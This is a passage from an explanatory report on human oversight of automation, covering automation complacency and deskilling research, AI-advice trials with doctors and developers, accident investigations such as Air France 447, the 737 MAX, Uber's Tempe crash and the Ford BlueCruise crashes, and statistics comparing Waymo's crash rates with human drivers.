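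The effect of conversation on attention is well supported, but it varies between people. Strayer and colleagues later identified a small percentage of "supertaskers" who could drive and talk with no loss of performance.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known argument that automating people's work to avoid their errors can make the tasks left to them harder. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft.

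She starts with designers, who see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are often an arbitrary collection, and the operator gets little support in doing them. Typically the operator must watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

Taking over from a machine requires physical skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and corrects, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or a mistake in their own last action. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, and so need more skill than usual.

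It also requires knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it. They also need a picture of what the process is doing now, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who must suddenly take over from a machine cannot do.

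In Mackworth's experiments, participants became worse at detecting signals but did not stop detecting them. Bainbridge therefore overstates his findings when she cites them as showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Her more original point is that companies install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions, which she calls "an impossible task". If the computer uses more information, and uses it faster, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

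Finally, the problem gets worse as automation becomes more reliable. Operators of the most reliable systems rarely have to respond to alarms, so they get almost no practice and may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time were relying on skills that former manual operators had brought with them, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

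Her proposed remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, training them on simulators, and designing automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. She argued that the response must be automatic if a failure develops within seconds. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of a failure would be too severe, she argued, they shouldn't build the plant.

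The paper contains almost no measurements of its own, and it does not show that automation makes accidents more common. A plant with bored, unpractised operators could still be safer than one run by hand if its machinery rarely failed. Later experiments tested individual steps in its argument.

### Automation complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people stop checking a machine that seems steady. In a simple computer flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored four gauges for faults. The participants had to catch any faults it missed.

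*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (about 56%). For the others, it alternated between these levels. The experimenters told everyone that the system was not completely reliable, but also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

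Participants whose automation varied in reliability soon caught over 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose automation had constant reliability caught only about a third, with no significant difference between high and low reliability. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a total failure. The constant group improved but never did as well as the other group.

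In the 1993 paper, participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore came from how people divided their attention. Giving the gauges less attention is not obviously foolish when the instructions are to concentrate on something else. But the instructions were the same whether reliability was steady or varied, so they can't explain why steady automation led people to check less.

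The figures also show how more faults can go uncaught when a person supervises a more reliable machine. Of 96 faults an hour, the steady machine caught 87.5% and missed 12. A supervisor who caught a third of those would leave 8 uncaught. The varying machine caught about 72% on average and missed about 27, but a supervisor who caught 80% of those would leave only about 5.

Improving a machine does harm only when people's vigilance falls faster than the machine's failures do. Even with no supervision, a machine that caught more than about 94% of the faults would do better than the varying machine with its attentive supervisor. Partial automation in cars is a worrying case because it can be good enough to seem dependable while still needing a human to prevent crashes. Very reliable machines may fail so rarely that nobody is ready for the failure that matters. Parasuraman's team raised this concern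 about systems between 99% and 100% reliable.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent this. They also concluded that both groups are prone to automation bias, and that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook problems it doesn't flag.

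### What pilots keep and what they lose

Bainbridge's claim about skills can be tested on airline pilots, who work with automation for most of their careers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, but only two said they even sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off.

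The pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill and generally held their course and altitude when flying by hand. They controlled speed worst when they steered by hand with some automation still on. In that setup, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while climbing away from an abandoned landing, compared with only 2 of 32 when more of the automation was off. Casner and colleagues suggested that this hurried phase of flight may have overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and control skills, but that doesn't explain why they did better with less automation.

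The pilots found navigation much harder. Without the flight computer and its map, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven flew to the wrong point for abandoning the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. Nearly all could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

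The experimenters then secretly disabled the warnings that would normally alert the crew and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 triggered the stall warning, which shakes the control column. Half of the pilots had at most two such warnings, and the rest had between 4 and 13. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instruments did no better than the others.

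Roughly every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% when flying with the fewest aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and took longer to recover from the false airspeed (0.76).

These results fit Bainbridge's account of mental skills better than her account of physical ones. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown for years without automation, so it can't show that automation caused the weaknesses. The pilots who daydreamed may have been less able navigators to begin with.

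Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced software that points out possible growths. In colonoscopies done without the software, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

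### Taking back the wheel

Car drivers have less training than pilots and much less time to act. Researchers usually measure takeover time from a warning to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of a little under three seconds. Drivers were slower when they had a phone or tablet in their hands, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

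An average takeover time under three seconds may be misleading, because experimenters often create emergencies that make people react as fast as they can. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers without time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control. The median was about 4.5 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6 when they had been reading. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than 600 feet in six seconds.

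Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are able to drive well. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Bainbridge predicted something similar for control rooms, where an operator who takes over can act at once but needs time to understand what is going on.

Partial automation gives people no such handover period, because they are supposed to be watching all along. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan and colleagues, 2021) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that filmed 20 volunteers for a month in cars with driver assistance. Drivers whose system both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone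 or taking their hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start. They seem to have learned from a few weeks of uneventful driving that they could pay less attention.

In a 2024 study by the same institute, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which reminds drivers to pay attention. They learned how the reminders worked and often did just enough to stop them before going back to what they had been doing. Both studies had few drivers and no randomly assigned comparison group, but unlike the simulator studies, they followed people in real traffic for weeks.

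### Professionals working with language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to write answers by training on enormous amounts of text. Unlike an autopilot, it produces reasons, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. Bainbridge's problem of checking a machine's judgement applies directly to language models.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received only correct advice. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. The doctors scored 85% on average with the correct advice and 73% with the flawed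 advice.

As the 2010 review would have predicted, training did not prevent doctors from following bad advice. But the comparison exaggerates how much the bad advice hurt them, because the other group had correct advice on every case and would have scored higher even if nobody had trusted the wrong answers. A trial needs a group working without advice to show whether wrong advice leaves doctors worse off than no advice.

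*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) included such a baseline, although the system it tested was not a language model. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Clinicians were right 73% of the time alone, and about 11 percentage points less often with advice from a deliberately biased system. Explanations of the system's reasoning did not significantly help, which is discouraging for Bainbridge's suggestion that computers should decide in ways the operator can follow.

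The effect of reliability has also appeared among professionals. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) randomly assigned 181 recruiters AI help of differing quality for assessing job applications. Those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, apparently because they put in less effort. This resembles the flight simulation result, except that the recruiters were doing their ordinary work.

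Language models may also keep people from learning the skills needed to supervise those models. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers a programming task using tools they had not used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a test afterwards of what they had learned, the group with the assistant scored 50% and the group without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The test came straight after the task, so it did not measure effects on skills people already had. But the result supports Bainbridge's worry that the second generation of operators may never learn by hand what the first one knew.

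These trials suggest that the older effect recurs in people who work with AI, but none followed professionals using a language model for months while its error rate changed. Such a trial would be the closest equivalent to the complacency experiments. It would also need to count the model's correct advice, because a doctor who sometimes accepts bad advice may still do better overall than one who gets no advice.

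### Limits of the experiments

Automation fails far more often in laboratory experiments than in everyday use. Even the most reliable automation in the complacency experiment failed twice every ten minutes, while a driver may travel thousands of miles before driver assistance makes a dangerous mistake. If people check less as failures become rarer, the experiments probably understate complacency on the road.

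Experimental conditions can bias the results in either direction. Volunteers who know that someone is watching may be more careful than usual, and Casner's question every two minutes may have brought participants' attention back to the flight. Mackworth found that a telephone call halfway through a session temporarily restored his participants' performance. But a simulator poses no physical danger, so a driver who would put the phone down in heavy rain may keep talking in simulated rain.

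The samples are also small, often fewer than 50 people, and many of the participants were students. This casts doubt on the size of an effect more than on its direction when the effect has appeared in many different tasks, as the vigilance decrement has. The finding that 12 of 16 pilots followed a broken altimeter does not give a rate for real flights, because Casner's team had removed the two safeguards most likely to catch the fault by disabling the warning system and telling the copilot not to point out problems.

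## What accident investigations find when people and automation fail together

Casner's team removed the pilots' safeguards on purpose. After a real accident, investigators work backwards to find out why the safeguards failed.

### How a no-blame investigation works

In the United States this job falls mostly to the NTSB. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the agency must establish the cause or probable cause of every civil aviation accident and of certain accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. It does not assign fault. Its regulations define an investigation as a fact-finding proceeding with "no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The agency restates these rules at the front of *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System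 and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), its report on a woman's death in Arizona. The French equivalent, the BEA, says at the start of its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that it investigates solely to improve aviation safety.

The idea is that people talk more freely to investigators who aren't trying to punish them. It only partly works, because police and prosecutors look into the same crashes. A driver in one of the Ford crashes described below talked to the police and to Ford, but declined through his lawyer to talk to the NTSB. Investigators therefore rely heavily on evidence that doesn't depend on people being candid. For the 2025 collision over Washington, the NTSB formed 13 groups on subjects such as aircraft systems, air traffic control and human performance (Francis, 2026, *Preventing the Next Tragedy*).

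Investigators sometimes rely on physical evidence. In one crash in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a car hit a stationary Honda at night, and a witness remembered no lights on the Honda. A bulb's filament stretches in an impact if it is hot. A laboratory found a stretched filament in the Honda's left tail-light, so its brake light or parking light had been on.

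Investigators must get other evidence from the company under investigation. Ford's engineers had to retrieve and decrypt the driving data for the NTSB, and one module had recorded nothing about the crash.

At the end of an investigation, the NTSB's members vote in public on a statement of probable cause, usually followed by contributing factors, and on recommendations. They have no formula for distinguishing a cause from a contributing factor. The probable cause can have several parts and can name an organisation as well as a person, so it is broader than the single "critical reason" in the crash causation survey. The board addresses its recommendations to particular bodies but can't force anyone to adopt them.

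### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft went from normal cruise at 35,000 feet to the sea in four and a half minutes, according to AeroSafety World (2012), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine.

Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings stopped agreeing with one another. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The captain was on his rest break, so two copilots were at the controls. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up.

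According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain returned to the cockpit. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The false airspeed readings lasted less than a minute, so the crew had working instruments for most of the fall, and at first they could have recovered the aircraft.

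The pilots seem never to have understood that they were in a stall, even though the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. This may be partly because of how the warning worked. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning came back.

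Neither copilot had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, and the rules did not require it. Airbus and the regulators knew that this model of probe iced up, because other crews had reported losing their airspeed readings. Air France had begun replacing the probes only days before the accident and had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Regulators later ordered airlines to replace the probes, and the BEA recommended training in high-altitude handling and stalls.

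AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the official sequence of events, which starts with the disagreement between the airspeed readings and continues with "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". FlightGlobal thought it unusual that the BEA gave "causes" in the plural and at such length. The short summary on the BEA's web page, *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*, lists icing, false speeds, a stall and the collision with the ocean, but does not mention the pilots.

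### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Air France pilots, who lost the help of automation, the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to counteract it. Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 11 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots countered this with the switches on the control column, MCAS waited five seconds and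 pushed the nose down again. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to his first officer, who couldn't keep up.

The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manual with the agreement of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and respond within a few seconds. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off, whereas real crews had to find the fault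 among several warnings at once.

The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the electric power to the tail and landed safely. This can suggest that the crew that crashed was at fault, or that survival had come to depend on who was in the cockpit.

The FAA had delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing employees. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The Ethiopian crew knew about the procedure and cut the power to the tail's motor, but they were going so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

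Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose is too high, and can't overpower the pilot. Pilots must now train for it in a simulator.

When Ethiopia published its final report on the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2022, the NTSB and the BEA accepted the central role of MCAS but objected that it said too little about what the crew did, including leaving the engines at take-off power.

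### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The operator behind the wheel was paid to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling mostly on a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. The programmers also hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

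The software first placed the woman in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms and wanted to give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. It no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and started to slow gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

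The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that controlled the system, but the tablet's records showed no such use. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react in time.

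Uber's decisions made this easier. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed the operators but seldom checked the footage, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its rule against phones and dismissed nine. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test such cars.

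The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the car. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of protection against automation complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an "inadequate safety culture". The pedestrian's drug impairment and Arizona's insufficient oversight also contributed.

When Uber went back to public roads nine months later, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention live and kept Volvo's braking switched on. It limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. It had also removed the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

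### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

The Tempe operator was an employee with three weeks' training, whereas BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, is for ordinary customers. They may take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, as long as they keep watching the road.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit two cars that had stopped because one had broken down, killing both of their drivers. Neither Ford recorded any braking or evasive steering by the driver or the car.

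Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for cars. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. A separate emergency braking system could work at those speeds, but Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect the system to react in conditions like these. In Philadelphia the sensors first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale where braking required five.

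Safety therefore depended on the driver, and Ford used a camera to check that the driver was watching. The system gave a warning after five seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and otherwise looked mostly at the screen showing directions to a charging station. The car travelled about 550 feet in that time, and the monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout.

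It also classified the Philadelphia driver as attentive, with high confidence. A photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object just above the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that the object was probably a phone, and that the system couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at something held up in front of the road.

The NTSB listed the driver's failings first in the probable cause of each crash. In San Antonio it cited distraction stemming from overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia it cited impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, along with distraction and misuse of the system. The car's inability to detect the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash, and the Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol was four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, may also have contributed. The driver's speed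 and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise respect speed limits contributed to the Philadelphia crash. The system allowed cruising at up to 20 mph over the posted limit, and drivers could use it with emergency braking turned off.

The NTSB (2026) was as critical of federal oversight as of Ford when it announced these findings on 31 March 2026. No federal rule requires partial automation to record crash data or sets a standard for how well a car must monitor its driver. NHTSA orders manufacturers to report crashes involving these systems, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB.

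The agency made six new recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require crash recording, automatic notification of the manufacturer and effective driver monitoring, and asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is engaged. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the agency had already asked six manufacturers for better ways to detect inattentive drivers. NHTSA has since issued a standard for emergency braking that covers crashes like these two, but it had missed its legal deadline for requiring new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving.

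### The collision over Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The accident is a useful contrast because no automatic system was flying either aircraft into danger.

About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. A radio transmission from the helicopter probably blocked part of that instruction. The crew replied that they had the aircraft in sight and would keep clear of it themselves, but they may have been looking at a different aircraft. At about the same moment, the jet's collision-warning system alerted its pilots to traffic. The system does not issue instructions to climb or descend that close to the ground, where following them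 could be dangerous.

The helicopter was also too high. It hit the jet at nearly 300 feet, on a route with a 200-foot ceiling. FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* (2026) lists the Black Hawk's altimeter errors and the controllers' workload among the factors the NTSB named. In tests on similar helicopters, investigators had found altimeters reading around 100 feet too low in flight, so the crew could have believed they were close to the 200-foot limit.

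The crew failed to avoid the jet, but the NTSB began its probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). AVweb's *NTSB DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable* adds that several organisations had failed to deal with risks they knew about. The FAA already had the records of the 85 close encounters near the airport. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management at both the FAA and the army.

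The board issued 50 recommendations to the FAA, the army and others. The FAA had already restricted helicopter flights near the airport and stopped relying on pilots there to keep their aircraft apart by sight.

### The last error and what lies beneath it

In nearly all of these accidents, someone made a late mistake that a better-prepared or more attentive person might have avoided. Investigators also found underlying failures of design, training or supervision that had existed for months or years. The Washington case shows that this pattern doesn't depend on automation, since a badly placed helicopter route, like badly designed software, can leave a crew with a few seconds to avoid disaster.

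The best evidence that the older failures mattered comes from tests that kept the human error but changed the design. For the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road, with its standard emergency braking switched on and a driver who did nothing. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course and found that a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

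Few other crashes have had a test like Tempe's, and the pattern is weaker elsewhere. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and driving 27 mph over the limit, which is dangerous in any car. The NTSB found only that collision avoidance would have been more likely to help if the driver had kept to the speed limit.

The board also makes a judgement when it chooses the order of its findings. Homendy objected to the 94% figure because it relieved carmakers and road designers of responsibility. Yet the board listed the driver first in the Tempe and BlueCruise cases, and the regulator first in the Washington case. Each order is defensible, since attentive drivers or better-designed cars could have prevented the road crashes. Counting only the first item on each list would give a figure much like the 94%.

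Criminal courts are more likely than accident investigators to hold only the person at the controls responsible. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable for the Tempe death, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The Philadelphia driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, according to Newsday, and was still awaiting a trial date in March 2026.

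Investigators may find organisational failures partly because they look for them. Their purpose is to make recommendations, and it's much easier to recommend something to Ford or the FAA than to every tired or distracted person. Almost any organisation would look careless after two years of scrutiny. To show that a weak safety culture causes crashes, someone would have to examine similar companies that haven't had a crash, which accident investigators don't do.

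### What crash files leave out

The more serious objection to relying on accident investigations is that they leave out the crashes automation prevents. Suppose a braking system prevents a hundred deaths in a year and causes one by braking for no reason. Investigators would write an accurate report on the one death, and someone who read only that report would want the system removed.

The reports include a little information about similar trips that ended differently. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, its test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. Before Air France 447, other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and carried on safely. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, drivers ahead of the Fords swerved around the stationary cars,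 but the driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers.

Despite its findings, the NTSB still sees automation as a way to make driving safer. It told the Senate, in testimony about the Tempe crash, that automated vehicles and collision avoidance could significantly reduce crashes and deaths. Much of what it recommended to Ford and NHTSA was more automation, such as emergency braking that drivers can't turn off and cameras that are harder to fool.

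Judging whether a system saves more lives than it takes requires counting its uses as well as its failures. A rough count was possible for the 737 MAX, which had made something like half a million flights before its grounding. Its two fatal crashes amounted to about four per million flights, compared with about one per five million worldwide, based on IATA's figures for 2025. At the worldwide rate, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in half a million flights would be about one in 200. The crash record was therefore strong evidence against the aircraft even before investigators had finished explaining the crashes.

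Nobody can reliably calculate crashes per mile for partial automation in cars. At best, only the manufacturers know how many miles people drive with these systems on. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how many crashes they report and in how they learn of them, so a company that looks harder for its crashes will appear to have a more dangerous system.

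## Driverless cars measured against human drivers

Driverless taxis are easier to judge than partial automation because Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs most driverless taxis in the United States, publishes its mileage. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

### How many miles without a death

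The rule of three shows how many miles a car must drive without a fatal crash to establish that such crashes are rare. If the chance of a fatal crash on each mile is a very small number p, the chance of driving N miles without one is (1 − p)^N, or approximately e^(−pN). This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so driving N miles without a fatal crash puts an upper limit of about 3/N on p, with 95% confidence.

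At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate) to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) got 275 million miles from the slightly lower death rate of the time, and calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

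Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly that far, but they have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, so there may have been others since.

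After two deaths, the upper limit rises from 3/N to about 6.3/N, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which is twice the national rate. The Waymo doesn't seem to have caused either crash, but a fair comparison that left them out would also have to leave out the thousands of deaths in the national rate from crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

The national rate also isn't quite the right benchmark for a fleet. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is the second kind, because its total doesn't include the other car's miles. The matching human figure is the number of drivers in fatal crashes per mile. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 such drivers over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, on roads other than freeways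 in the four urban areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024.

At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars really have been in only two, that is encouraging, but drivers with the average human rate would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time by luck. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test its fatal crash rate. It points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence than a count of real crashes, because Waymo tested its own software on its own reconstructions.

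### The insurers' study

Crashes that cause injury or damage are far more common than fatal ones, so they can reveal a difference between a driverless fleet and human drivers much sooner. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies running automated vehicles to report crashes. Teoh and two co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) started from those reports, up to the end of 2024.

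Companies had filed 1,692 reports, but many were duplicates or updates, so they covered only 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed about a quarter of these because the automation wasn't driving, the car wasn't on a public road, or the incident wasn't what most people would call a crash, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also removed two that had no usable description, which left 736 crashes.

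Most of the 736 crashes were very minor. People rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, but the companies had to report any contact that caused damage. The researchers therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them with no human driver in the car.

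Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, so 64 crashes is a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The count of 64 could have been about a quarter higher or lower by chance, so the study's 95% range for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
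|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is weak evidence. According to Collision Repair Mag, it rests on about 555,000 miles, and with one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate. The mix of cities barely affects the total, even though Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix, where people crash most often. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a human rate of 3.84 per million miles and a reduction of 67%, practically the same as without weighting.

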